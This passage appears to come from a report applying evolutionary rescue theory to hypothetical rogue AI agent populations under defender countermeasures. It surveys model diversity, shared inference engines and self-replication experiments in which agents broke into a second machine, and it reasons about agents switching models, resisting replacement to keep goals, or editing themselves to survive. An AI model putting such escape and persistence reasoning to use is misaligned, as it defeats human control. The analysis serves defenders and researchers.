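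Jensen also objected that some biologists had inferred soft sweeps because they rarely saw the genetic traces that hard sweeps should leave. When other researchers tried the best available tests on simulated data, the tests seldom detected more than half of the hard sweeps, and they did worse if the population had recently shrunk.

Karasov and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence that Adaptation in Drosophila Is Not Limited by Mutation*, proposed that fruit fly populations are so large that nearly every possible single-letter mutation exists somewhere in them at any time. If so, there is hardly any difference between existing and new variants of that kind. Jensen replied that their estimate of the population size was orders of magnitude too high. The disagreement continued when *Soft Sweeps Are the Dominant Mode of Adaptation in the Human Genome* (Schrider and Kern, 2017) used machine learning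 on data from six human populations and attributed most recent human adaptation to soft sweeps.

Hermisson and Pennings answered the sceptics the same year with a review of the theory and data, which The Molecular Ecologist recommended in *This new review explains why soft sweeps are the bane* (2017). They concluded that soft patterns are frequent in fruit flies, humans and microbes, but accepted that adaptation often has a more complicated history than existing models can describe. Harris, Sackman and Jensen reanalysed three studies that had reported widespread soft sweeps in humans, flies and HIV in *On the unfounded enthusiasm for soft selective sweeps II* (2018). They found that the studies' methods often gave a soft-sweep result for simulated data with only a hard sweep or no selection.

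The blackgrass study is less open to this criticism, because Kersten and colleagues knew which mutations caused resistance and could count the haplotypes that carried them. More importantly, the dispute is mostly about how many copies of a variant leave lasting descendants, and rescue needs only one. Jensen accepts that adaptation from rare existing variants is important, and expects it usually to end in a hard sweep, where a single copy leaves all the lasting descendants. Existing variation can still save a population on that view.

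### How much new mutation can add

New mutation may also contribute more than the weed studies suggest. In *Scaling the fitness effects of mutations*, Stearns, Zhou and Fenster (2025) used a chemical to cause mutations in seeds from two lines of thale cress (*Arabidopsis thaliana*), a small plant common in genetics research. Each mutant line received roughly as many mutations as would normally build up over 150 generations. One original line came from Missouri and the other from Cape Verde, and the Cape Verde line grew poorly at the test site in Maryland. The researchers planted 5,520 mutant and untreated seedlings there and recorded which survived the winter and how large they grew.

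No mutant line did significantly better than its untreated control. But across all the lines, the average effect of a mutation was slightly positive in the poorly adapted plants and indistinguishable from zero in the others. Stearns and colleagues estimate that mutation alone would need about 3,400 generations to bring the Cape Verde line close to the Missouri line's performance, or about 3,400 years in the wild, where the plant usually has one generation a year.

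They consider this fairly rapid and conclude that new mutations can contribute significantly to local adaptation. Their estimate is for mutations accumulating without selection, and selection for useful ones should shorten the wait. It also concerns general performance, which depends on many small effects, whereas one mutation can make a weed resistant to a herbicide. Even so, a population that halves each generation couldn't wait nearly that long.

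### Many hybrids with one weakness

In 1970 a fungal disease, southern corn leaf blight, spread through maize fields across the United States. Farmers were growing many hybrids, but most had the same type of cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus. Cytoplasm contains a little DNA of its own, which a plant inherits from its mother. Seed companies had bred this type, known as Texas cytoplasm, into their hybrids because it stopped the mother plants from making pollen, which saved the cost of removing their tassels by hand.

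Texas cytoplasm also made plants highly susceptible to a new strain of the fungus. By commonly quoted estimates, about 85% of the country's maize had this cytoplasm, and the blight destroyed about 15% of the national crop. The susceptible hybrids differed in many nuclear genes, but those differences gave little protection against a fungus that exploited the cytoplasm they shared. Their effective diversity against this strain was therefore close to one. Breeders still had some maize with ordinary cytoplasm, which was much less vulnerable, so seed companies could return to it within a few seasons.

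## How far the theory carries over to AI lineages

The formula for rescue by existing copies doesn't cover public models that no rogue agent is running, because standing variation includes only variants already present in the population.

Public models could still matter, but how depends on when and where rogue agents start using them. A rogue population might already run several models when a countermeasure arrives, or it might download a new one afterwards. Several rogue populations might also arise separately and start from different models.

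### Variety inside the population and outside it

The theory applies most directly to a population that already runs several models. The starting frequency p₀ is then the fraction of agents whose model withstands the countermeasure, which was fifty in a thousand in the invented example. Those agents don't need to notice or respond to the threat.

A rogue population would not necessarily contain different models. If it grew from one agent by plain copying, every member would run the same model. But a population can also add members without making exact copies, as Crawley and Tanaka (2026) point out in *Ecology of AI Agents*, a theoretical paper on how populations of misaligned agents might grow. For example, it might deploy an open-weight model on computers it had acquired, or recruit AI systems that were already running. Either could bring in models different from the founder's.

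A mixed population can also lose its variety before any countermeasure arrives. Suppose half the agents run a model that makes 10% fewer copies per round than the rest. After 50 rounds, only about one agent in 200 will run that model. The yeast populations at the higher lithium dose also lost their variety, apparently because one genotype took over. The loss would be slower if different models suited different machines, since no single model would then be best everywhere.

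Downloading a model after the countermeasure arrives is more like migration. Let m be the chance that a vulnerable agent obtains a resistant model and gets it running in a given generation. Replacing the mutation rate u with m in the formula for new mutation gives an expected N₀m/r new resistant agents. Bacteria can pick up a resistance gene from an unrelated species and keep the rest of their DNA. An agent that changes its model but keeps its memory and scaffold does something similar, although the model is by far the largest part of the agent.

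Mutation can occur in any breeding fly, whatever happens outside the barn. Downloading, however, requires a working connection, suitable hardware and a website that still offers the files, so m could drop to zero for the whole population at once. But a downloaded model arrives complete and other people have usually run it already, whereas most random mutations are useless or harmful.

If separate rogue populations start from different models, each may be uniform. A countermeasure against one model could then wipe out one population and leave the others untouched. If the others spread to the machines the lost population had occupied, defenders would see the total number of rogue agents fall and then rise again. This would resemble evolutionary rescue, although the original population would still have died out. It would require several independent escapes, and nobody has yet found even one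 self-sustaining rogue population.

### When agents change themselves on purpose

The biological formulas assume that useful mutations are rare accidents. In the running example, where the mutation rate is one in a million, rescue is more likely to come from existing copies of the variant than from new mutations if more than 0.03% of the population carries it.

If agents can edit their scaffold or fine-tune their model, the mutation rate u may be much larger. A tenfold increase would raise the chance of rescue by new mutation from 3.9% to 33%, and a hundredfold increase would raise it to 98%. A thousandfold increase, to one in a thousand, would produce about 3,000 new copies of the variant during the decline, making rescue nearly certain even if no copies existed beforehand. Existing copies would then outnumber new ones only if more than 30% of the population already had the variant, up from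 0.03%.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare three ways in which a population could adapt after its environment changes. In their model, individuals choose between two actions. In each generation only one of the actions succeeds, and anyone who chose the other leaves no offspring. If the first action succeeds with probability p, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a fraction p of its members choose it. A lineage in which a different fraction f choose it loses some growth each generation, and Lo and Zhao show that the loss is

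p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

Suppose p is 0.8, and most of the population belongs to a lineage with f = 0.5. The loss is then 0.19, so the lineage's growth factor each generation is typically about 18% below the best possible. If behaviour is fixed at birth, the population can improve only as a better lineage outgrows this one. A lineage with the ideal behaviour will typically need about 36 generations to catch up if it starts at one thousandth of the common lineage's size, and about 72 if it starts at one millionth. Lo and Zhao prove that this kind of adaptation can take arbitrarily long when the best behaviour is rare enough at the start.

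In the second mechanism, individuals learn and pass on what they have learned, so adaptation no longer depends on rare variants. If each generation in the example closed half the gap between 0.5 and 0.8, the loss would fall to about 2% of its original size within three generations, even if no individual had started with the right behaviour. In the third mechanism, agents also generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. This is the fastest of the three when learning is effective enough. Extra variants always help, but on hard problems the benefit approaches a ceiling.

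A rogue agent can improve its behaviour only while it is still running, so how much deliberate change can achieve depends heavily on how fast the countermeasure works. Suppose the countermeasure halves the number of vulnerable agents in the invented example, initially 950, every two hours. Together they have about 2,700 hours of running time left. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per hour of finding a change that works, there is about a 94% chance that at least one succeeds. If their number halves every minute instead, they have only 23 hours between them, and the chance falls to about 2%.

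This calculation treats the agents' attempts as independent. Agents that share a model may all try the same wrong ideas, which would lower the chance that any of them finds a solution. But an agent that did find one could send it to the others, whereas a resistant fly can pass its gene only to its offspring.

Deliberate changes can also make things worse. Lo and Zhao show that if agents test their variants against the wrong target, a wider search only moves them toward that target faster. An agent can easily check that an edited copy of itself runs, but it is harder to find out whether the copy would withstand a countermeasure, especially if the agent doesn't know what stopped the others.

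In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris (2026) models AI systems that design their own successors, and finds that their fitness need not rise over time and may even fall to zero. If fitness has an upper limit and every system has some fixed chance of also producing an exact, unchanging copy of itself, the population converges on the highest fitness it can reach. In Harris's model, however, humans decide how much computing power each lineage gets, and a rogue population would have escaped that control. The result still suggests that a lineage which kept rewriting itself would benefit from leaving some copies unchanged.

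How fast agents can change also depends on what they change. Editing a file of instructions takes seconds, and repairing or replacing a scaffold might take minutes or hours. Fine-tuning requires training data and processor time. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, a 13.5-gigabyte quantized model takes about 18 minutes to download, while the 119 gigabytes of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B take more than two and a half hours. Training a capable base model from scratch requires a lot of data and takes weeks or months on thousands of specialized processors.

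A rogue population therefore has no single value of u. It may be high for instructions and scaffolds, which makes their initial variety less important. For capable base models it is practically zero, because the population couldn't train one in time and would have to use models people had already trained. Existing variety matters most if a countermeasure exploits something a model learned in its original training that new instructions or light fine-tuning cannot remove.

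### What a lineage keeps when it changes its model

Whether a lineage remains the same lineage after changing its model depends on what its members inherit. Harris counts every program descended from a given program as part of its lineage, even if the two have almost nothing in common. The narrower definition used here requires copies to inherit weights, instructions or scaffold. If an agent installed an unrelated model with blank instructions and a different scaffold, the new agent would belong to the original agent's lineage under Harris's definition but not under the narrower one.

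An OpenClaw agent that changed its model could keep the small text files that hold its identity and memory. If those files also state the agent's aims, the new model can read them and continue the work. The files are easy to alter, and each note an agent adds is a small heritable change. Agents could also combine files from different lineages, which is much harder with the genes of two animal species.

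But text can't make every model behave the same way, because training limits what a model will do regardless of its instructions. For example, one of the Qwen models that Air and colleagues tested often refused to copy itself. If a lineage passed its files to a model that refused to copy them, the lineage would end there, even though its instructions and memory were intact.

If an agent's aims are in its model's weights, replacing the model may end the lineage in the sense that matters to the agent. Suppose fine-tuning has given one model an unusual goal. Exact copies will share that goal, but a different model downloaded from a public website will not. An agent that pursued the goal and could reason about its successors would have grounds to refuse the replacement, even if refusing left it open to a countermeasure against its current model. It might accept a derivative of the same base model,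 which would probably keep more of the goal but would also be more likely to be vulnerable to the same countermeasure.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry doubts that present systems have goals of this kind. In *What Does AI Want?*, he argues that evolved creatures have lasting drives tied to their own survival, whereas AI systems have narrow targets that depend on context and involve no sense of self. If he is right, current agents have no goal of their own to protect by refusing a new model. They might still refuse because of how people had instructed or trained them.

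Repeated countermeasures could also favour lineages that pass on text and can replace their model. If defenders kept disabling one model after another, lineages that never changed models would die out more often. Nobody has observed this in AI agents, and it would require enough lineages of both kinds for selection to act on.

### What a countermeasure acts on

Even a population with many models may have no variety that matters against a particular countermeasure. The table groups countermeasures by what they act on.

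| What the countermeasure acts on | Example | Agents likely to survive | How much model variety helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | Exploiting a weakness the model learned in training | Agents on models without that weakness | A lot, if other models are capable enough |
| One scaffold | Exploiting a security flaw in the agent software | Agents on other scaffolds, whatever their model | Little, if they all use the same scaffold |
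| One provider | Closing the accounts that agents use to rent a model | Agents with another provider or their own weights | Some, if the agents can reach or run another model |
| A need all variants share | Cutting off computing power or network access | Agents that still have what they need | Very little |

The effect of the countermeasure also depends on how it reaches the agents. Removing a model from a public website prevents new downloads but does not affect copies already running elsewhere. Closing an account at a provider can stop an agent immediately, but the agent may resume with a different provider if its files survive on another computer.

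Model variety helps least against a countermeasure that removes something every agent needs. If no agent can run without a processor, losing access to processors leaves every model with fewer than one successor on average. The population then has no chance of rescue, however many variants already exist.

A shortage of computing hardware is different from a complete loss, because some models need less hardware than others. If defenders cut rogue agents off from data-centre processors but not from home computers, a small quantized model might keep running when a large one could not. The useful variety in this case is in how much memory the models need. Similarly, an agent that carries its own weights can keep working without a network connection, but it can't send copies to other machines, so it would survive without helping the population recover.

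Shared needs such as processors and networks are therefore attractive targets for defenders, but ordinary users need them too. Defenders would have to distinguish rogue agents from ordinary users to cut off only the agents. The effects may also be temporary. In 2021 police forces from eight countries seized servers behind Emotet, a large network of infected computers, and within a year it was spreading again. This suggests that destroying shared infrastructure may not be enough if someone can replace it. Emotet was run by people who could rebuild it, so its return isn't evidence that AI agents could recover on their own.

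Each countermeasure would also change the population that faces the next one. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarizes an argument by the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They warn that imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help a system escape that control. They compare this with bacteria and pests becoming resistant to antibiotics and pesticides. The comparison works best when some agents survive and can still multiply, because selection can't occur otherwise.

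### When there are too few survivors

Suppose the fifty survivors run a model that the countermeasure cannot affect. Orr and Unckless assume that each survivor's chance of founding a lasting line doesn't depend on how many others there are. That may be wrong for agents that need to cooperate.

Some animals do better in larger groups. In 1932, the ecologists Allee and Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. A *strong Allee effect* occurs when cooperation matters so much that a population below some minimum size shrinks, while a larger one in the same conditions would grow.

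Crawley and Tanaka apply this idea to AI agents that work together to gain computing resources and add more agents. Let p(N) be the chance that N agents succeed in a joint attempt. A success adds κ (kappa) new agents per existing agent on average, and a fraction μ (mu) of the existing agents is lost during each attempt. The population therefore grows only if

p(N) > μ/κ.

If agents worked independently, the chance of success wouldn't depend on N, and there would be no minimum population. To describe cooperation, Crawley and Tanaka assume that a larger group can search more possibilities and share what it finds. Starting from a group of size N₀ with a known success rate p(N₀), they arrive at

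p(N) = 1 − (1 − p(N₀))(N/N₀)^(−β).

Here N₀ is the size of the tested group, not the population at the start of a decline, and β (beta) measures how much the agents gain from working together. In the paper's example, a group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time, growth requires a 20% success rate, and β is 0.035, which gives a minimum population of about 463.

With these values, the original thousand agents would succeed about 22% of the time, enough for the population to grow. The fifty survivors would succeed only 13.5% of the time. If 10% of the agents were lost during each attempt, the number of survivors would at first shrink by about 3% per attempt, even though the countermeasure no longer affected them. Under the rescue formula, fifty resistant agents would have a good chance of recovery if each left somewhat more than one successor on average, but here that would require several hundred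 agents.

With cooperation, five separate populations of 200 agents would each be below the minimum of 463 and decline, while a single population of 1,000 would grow. Several small populations with different models would therefore be less likely to all die out from a weakness in one model, but more likely to die out because each was too small.

The minimum of 463 is not an estimate for any real system. It would fall to about 86 if β were 0.07 instead of 0.035, and rise to about 870 if the group of 16 succeeded 8% of the time instead of 10%. This sensitivity matters for rescue because the survivors might be running a weaker model than the agents that defenders removed. Crawley and Tanaka also hold the mix of models fixed as the population changes size, whereas a countermeasure against one model would change the mix abruptly.

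They also assume that the fraction of agents lost doesn't depend on population size. If defenders had more trouble finding agents in a smaller population, a smaller fraction would be lost and the minimum could be lower. Crawley and Tanaka note that success on software reproduction tasks rises with the number of agents up to 1,024, but OpenAI's published multi-agent results on cybersecurity tasks go only up to 16. Neither set of results measures how well agents add more agents. The model gives a reason why survivors might die out, but we can't yet use it to estimate the minimum number they would need to persist.

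### Whether natural selection would apply at all

All of this assumes that rogue agents would form a population that natural selection could act on. Researchers disagree about how likely that is, though they agree on more than the tone of their debate suggests.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI systems can meet the usual conditions for natural selection. They vary in their algorithms, data and computing resources. New systems retain traits from old ones, because developers adapt earlier versions and systems can learn from one another. Some systems also spread better than others, and accurate, cheap or self-preserving ones are more likely to displace the rest. Most of the variation the paper describes is among AI systems in general, and it would count as standing variation in a rogue population only if it already existed among that population's members.

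The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, are more doubtful. They compare present AI development with the domestication of animals, where people choose which individuals reproduce. AI developers can favour systems that do what users want, just as breeders can favour docile animals, so competition among AI companies needn't produce selfish systems. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI could be a grave danger if it went feral, meaning it reproduced and competed without human supervision.

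Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the danger is closer. Their April 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that these correspond closely to domestication and going feral. A self-sustaining rogue population would belong to the ecosystem scenario. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how close such a population is, and less about what might happen if one existed.

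In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) gave two main reasons for urgency. They cited experiments in which AI systems had already copied themselves, including those by Air and colleagues. They also argued that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong, because people can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, and behavioural tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. With so much at stake, they thought regulators should act before the danger was certain.

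Boudry replied that breeders had domesticated dogs and other animals by judging their outward traits, without understanding their genes. Boudry also objected that precaution can itself do harm by delaying useful technologies. Even so, Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and expects people would need obedient AI systems to hunt down any feral ones.

The ecosystem scenario requires a population that can survive while people try to remove it, and the experiments with self-copying agents don't show this. Boudry's comparison with domestication explains why current systems may be controllable, but it offers little reassurance about agents that have already escaped human control.

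Computer viruses offer a partial test of how self-spreading software fares. As Boudry noted in an online discussion, they have circulated since the 1980s, with great variation and billions of possible targets, yet they have never taken over the internet. An industry works against them. Their record is good evidence that variety and the ability to spread aren't enough for lasting success. It is weaker evidence about AI agents, because people write most new viruses, while a capable agent might find its own response to a countermeasure.

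Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call for measurable criteria that regulators could use to judge when a system has become capable of evolving. They want assessments to cover the whole agent system, not just the model. That would suit the cases described here, since a lineage could change its model but keep its instructions, or change almost everything except its model.

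## Surveys of public models and agent software

An agent can switch models only if another capable model is available. Several surveys help estimate how many different options a rogue population would have.

### Counting models and their copies

Hugging Face held 2.96 million public models by August 2026, up from 2.43 million, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a machine-drafted summary of the company's mid-year report. The report counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. Constellation Research quotes the same figure from the report, along with 82,506 derivatives of Google's models and 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day.

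Such counts depend on how a derivative is defined. The same month, Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's claim that Qwen has more than 300,000 derivatives. In the spring, Hugging Face (2026) had counted more than 113,000 derivatives in the Qwen family, and over 200,000 when it included every model with Qwen in its tags.

Quantized versions are harder to count. Many people who run models on their own computers use a file format called GGUF, and most GGUF files are quantized. The mid-year report found 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Qwen's developers had published only 54. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) found 10,487 recorded quantizations of text-generating models in a dataset from July 2025. There doesn't seem to be a published total for the whole site. The first count covers only Qwen models, and the second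 leaves out every quantization whose maker didn't record the original model.

One model often has many quantized versions. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of what small models lose when compressed, tested 216 quantized builds of 27 models from 13 families. Some heavily compressed models could still write rare words that they could no longer define. A build was classed as unusable if its accuracy on the study's two tests fell to near zero compared with the same model's baseline. Counts of public models still include such unusable builds.

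### Family trees drawn from labels

People who upload a derivative model can record which model they started from and how they changed it. Laufer and colleagues used these labels to draw family trees for the 1.86 million models in their snapshot, and some branches were nearly 40 generations long.

The trees omit any relationship that nobody recorded, and they separate some related models. For example, Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B are two sizes in one series from Alibaba, but each is the root of its own tree. The number of trees would therefore overstate the number of independent origins.

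Laufer and colleagues then measured how alike related models were by comparing the text that describes each model on the site, such as its licence, languages and task. They gave less weight to terms that many models share. They included only fine-tuned models, because adapters and quantizations rarely have descendants. Models in the same tree resembled each other more than random pairs did, but siblings, meaning two models fine-tuned from the same parent, resembled each other more than they resembled the parent.

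If mutations were random, a model would resemble its parent more than its siblings, because it would differ from its parent only by its own changes but from a sibling by the changes in both. The observed result was the opposite, which suggests that people tend to change models in similar ways. For instance, many fine-tuned models drop most of their parent's languages but keep English. The listed task changed in 23% of cases, and nearly all of those changes followed a consistent order, with text generation coming before classification. Some descendants of a model that could run an agent may therefore be classifiers that cannot.

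These findings all concern descriptions of models. Laufer and colleagues found the same broad pattern when they repeated the comparison on model cards, the longer documents that accompany many models, and when they used other measures of text similarity, but they did not compare the models' weights or run any of the models. Some of the resemblance between siblings may come from the fine-tuning software, since about 30% of derivatives have a card with a phrase such as "automatically generated". Two people who use the same tool could produce nearly identical descriptions of models that behave differently.

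*Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (Tamura, Yano and colleagues, 2025) used the results of 2,934 models on about 21,000 test questions to try to predict which questions a given model would answer correctly. The method assumes that a model will perform much like its parent and other close relatives unless its own results suggest otherwise. On some tasks, this raised the correlation between predicted and actual performance by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with methods that ignored ancestry. This is some evidence that related models tend to have similar abilities, but it doesn't tell us whether one countermeasure would stop them all.

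### How new traits enter a family

When a few individuals start a new population, their descendants carry whatever versions of genes those founders happened to have. Biologists call this a *founder effect*. Cebrian looked for a similar effect in the spread of one trait, the ability to work with images as well as text.

Fine-tuning turned a text-generating model into a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, in only 50 of 22,928 recorded cases (0.2%). The rates for merges and quantizations were lower still. Among fine-tunes of vision-language models, 66% were also vision-language models. As a result, 94.5% of all fine-tuned vision-language models had a vision-language parent.

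Vision-language ability usually entered a family through a new model with no recorded parent. About 60% of all vision-language models lacked one. The first vision-language model came about a month after the first text model in Google's Gemma family, but 26 months after it in the GLM family from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Even a large family may therefore have no member with a particular trait the original lacked. If a rogue lineage needed such a trait, one new model from another developer might be more useful than thousands of derivatives of its current model. But vision is a hard trait to add, because it usually requires an extra component and a lot of paired images and text. Fine-tuning can much more easily change which requests a model refuses. Founder effects probably matter most for traits that depend on a model's architecture or original training.

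Cebrian notes that many vision-language models are built around an existing language model, and that people often fail to record a model's parent. Some apparent founders may therefore have inherited a weakness from an older family.

Cebrian also calculates an effective number of founders, which takes account of how unevenly they contribute. If the founders' shares of all descendants are p₁, p₂ and so on, the effective number is

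1 / (p₁² + p₂² + ...).

If four founders each have a quarter of the descendants, the effective number of founders is four. By the same formula, if 70% of the thousand imagined agents ran one model, 25% another and 5% a third, the effective number of models would be only about 1.8.

Cebrian lists the fifteen vision-language models with the most fine-tuned descendants of the same kind. A document-reading model from the Korean company Naver has 28% of these descendants, and the top three models have 49%. These are apparently shares of the fifteen models' total, since they add up to 100%, although Cebrian describes them as shares of all such fine-tunes. They give an effective number of about eight models.

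This number measures only how evenly the descendants are distributed. Effective diversity, as defined earlier, also depends on whether the models fail together, so it could be lower than eight even if all fifteen had equal shares.

### Which models people download

A rogue population would probably start with models that people already use, if only because popular scaffolds support them. Download figures are therefore a rough guide to which models might be common in such a population.

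Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. They excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models and 97.6% of all downloads. They then listed the 200 most downloaded models for each of 265 weeks. Because many models reappeared from week to week, the combined list had only 2,875 models, which accounted for 49.6% of downloads. In its spring report, Hugging Face attributes the 49.6% to just 200 models, apparently mistaking the size of the weekly list for the total.

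The mid-year report found that 1.5% of models, about 44,000, received 99.2% of downloads. It also found that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, compared with about half in the spring report. The half million new models added to the site can't explain the difference, because even if none of them had reached 200 downloads, the share would have risen only to about 60%. The two reports must therefore count downloads differently.

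Trained annotators recorded how people had made the 2,875 popular models. Over the whole period, about 21% of downloads went to models fine-tuned on labelled examples, another 16% to models that had received further general training, and 4% to quantizations. Quantizations rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025, when merged models accounted for only 1.3%. These shares cover models for images and speech as well as text.

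Three groups that repackage other people's models, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads of newly created models. They often quantize a model or convert it to a format that a particular program can read. A mistake in one group's conversions could cause the same fault in agents whose models came from several developers.

Downloads are only a rough measure of use. Automated systems can fetch the same files repeatedly, so Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day. Download counts can also understate use, because a single download can supply any number of copies. A rogue lineage that copied its weights from machine to machine would hardly appear in the statistics.

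### From three million models to fewer than a dozen developers

The numbers in the table fall quickly as the definition becomes stricter. The rows come from different sources and dates, so they aren't exact subsets of one another.

| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Public models on Hugging Face, August 2026 | 2.96 million |
| Models that receive 99.2% of downloads | About 44,000 |
| Text-generating models | No reliable total; about 20% of downloads in 2025 |
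| Mainline open language models, April 2026 | About 1,500 |
| Independently trained base models | No reliable total |
| Developers with leading open-weight models, late 2026 | About seven to ten |

According to the mid-year report, very small models, those with under a billion parameters, have received 83% of all downloads, and those above 100 billion have received 1%. One small model with 1.55 billion downloads in seven months turns sentences into lists of numbers, mainly for search, and can't write text or run an agent.

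*The ATOM Report* (2026) selects about 1,500 mainline open language models and tracks their adoption. Many of these models are closely related, because developers release each generation in several sizes and versions. Alibaba says it has released more than 460 open Qwen models.

It is hard to say how many of the 1,500 are distinct base models, because two sizes of a model may have separate weights but very similar training data. The number of developers is easier to estimate. In late 2026, the leading open-weight models include Xiaomi's MiMo, Z.ai's GLM, Moonshot's Kimi, and those of DeepSeek and Alibaba. Google's Gemma and the models of the French company Mistral bring the number of developers to seven. Adding MiniMax, Tencent and perhaps one other would make about ten, though the cutoff is a matter of judgment.

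Models from different developers are also sometimes more alike than they appear. Most American releases above 100 billion parameters in 2026 were built on Chinese models, according to the mid-year report. An agent that switched from a Chinese model to an American one might still be running a model derived from the same base.

Hardware also limits which models an agent can run. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz. At four bits each, its weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes. Large models often use only some of their parameters for each word, which saves computation, but the machine still has to store all of them. Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Z.ai publish almost nothing below 70 billion parameters, and a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 35 gigabytes at four bits, more than most consumer graphics cards hold. An agent on an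 ordinary home computer would therefore be able to use very little of what these four developers publish.

Other developers specialize in small models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes several open families that can run on consumer hardware, including Microsoft's Phi, the Allen Institute's OLMo, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Hugging Face's SmolLM, whose largest version has 1.7 billion parameters. A model that fits on a home computer isn't necessarily capable of running an agent, so only some of these families would provide usable variants.

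People use the leading open models very unevenly. At the start of 2026, Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* found that Qwen, and to a lesser extent DeepSeek, dominated adoption, while few people used models from newer entrants such as Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot. A capable but uncommon model resembles the rare variant in the theory of evolutionary rescue. If a countermeasure worked only against Qwen models, agents running Z.ai's GLM might survive it, though there might be very few.

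Developers also keep releasing new models. Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) lists fifteen notable releases between 16 June and 14 July, ranging from a speech model with 0.56 billion parameters to a multimodal model with 952 billion. A rogue population couldn't train a capable base model quickly, but it might not have to wait long for someone else to release one. Whether the new model would help depends on how similar it is to the models the countermeasure already affected.

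### Agent software and the programs beneath it

Scaffolds are harder to survey than models, partly because people can write their own and never publish them. Besides OpenClaw, well-known open frameworks include LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenHands. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a count of more than five million AI-related projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in late 2025, up from a million in 2020. This is a very loose upper limit for public scaffolds, since most of these projects have nothing to do with agents.

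Hugging Face has begun to track which coding agents contact its site directly. The AI Wire reports that Anthropic's Claude Code accounted for 67.8% of this traffic in April 2026, 6.4% in May and 44.4% in July. Nearly a quarter of July's traffic came from scaffolds not yet named in the dataset. These large swings suggest that a few heavy users can change the result, or that people switch scaffolds quickly. The figures cover traffic to only one website, so they leave out agents that never contact it. Claude Code also normally runs Anthropic's closed models, so its share is weak evidence about agents that use open weights.

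A scaffold also needs an *inference engine*, the program that loads a model's weights and calculates its responses. The search filters on Hugging Face list sixteen applications for running models, including vLLM, llama.cpp, MLX LM, LM Studio, Ollama and Jan. That count overstates the variety of engines, because Ollama, LM Studio and Jan can all use llama.cpp. All 216 builds in *Saying, Not Knowing* ran through Ollama on llama.cpp, even though they came from 13 model families.

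Llama.cpp is becoming more important as quantized models spread. The number of Hugging Face models that declare GGUF, the format llama.cpp uses, grew by 464% in seven months, while the number that declare Transformers, Hugging Face's own software library, grew by 16%. People even use llama.cpp to run models with trillions of parameters. vLLM, a separate engine, is more common on servers, so a rogue AI population spread across home computers and data centres might use both.

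Scaffolds may also share *protocols*, which are rules for exchanging information with other programs. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives agents a standard way to connect to tools and data. If two scaffolds follow the same protocol but use separately written code, a programming error in one may not occur in the other, but a flaw in the protocol could affect both.

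### Why a shared component is a shared weakness

Agents that run different models and scaffolds can still be stopped together if they share an engine. Suppose agents can use any of nine model families, three engines and five scaffolds, which makes 135 combinations. Defenders who find a flaw that disables one engine can stop 45 combinations at once. If 90% of the agents use that engine, 90% of them stop. The maize hybrids of 1970 differed in many genes but were vulnerable in the same way because they shared one type of cytoplasm.

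Ordinary software has had similar problems. In 2021 researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free program that many other programs used to record their activity. The flaw affected many companies' products, which otherwise had little in common, and some of the companies didn't know that their software contained Log4j.

Exploiting one flaw in a shared engine may not stop every agent that uses it, because agents may run different versions and some flaws affect only certain models or settings. Defenders also need to reach the affected program, which may be difficult if it accepts no connections from other machines.

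Agents on another engine could survive, and the rest might be able to switch engines if they were still running. Switching is usually easier than obtaining a new kind of model, although an agent may have to download the same model again in a different format. Agents could also repair the flaw. Millions of ordinary users depend on the same engines, so developers would have to publish a fix quickly, and a rogue agent could install it as easily as anyone else.

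## Experiments on which models can copy themselves

Hugging Face lists almost three million models, but researchers have shown only a few models copying themselves from one computer to another. Their experiments are the best available evidence on how many different models can do this, what hardware those models need, and whether one model can set up another, although none of the experiments was designed to study variety.

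The copying tasks varied widely in difficulty. Some researchers gave the agent access to a second computer, while others required it to gain access by itself. Some counted a copy as successful once it answered a request, whether or not it could make further copies. Success rates are therefore hard to compare across experiments, and comparisons within one experiment are more reliable.

### Models that have succeeded

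Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested four open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen series and six closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each agent started on one machine in an isolated network. It had to break into a second machine, install a model and scaffold there, and get the model to respond. The table gives the results against the first target for the four Qwen models and the newest closed model from each company.

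| Model doing the work | Model it installed | Success rate without refusals | Success rate with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 19% (9 of 47) | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Itself | 0% (0 of 25) | 0% |
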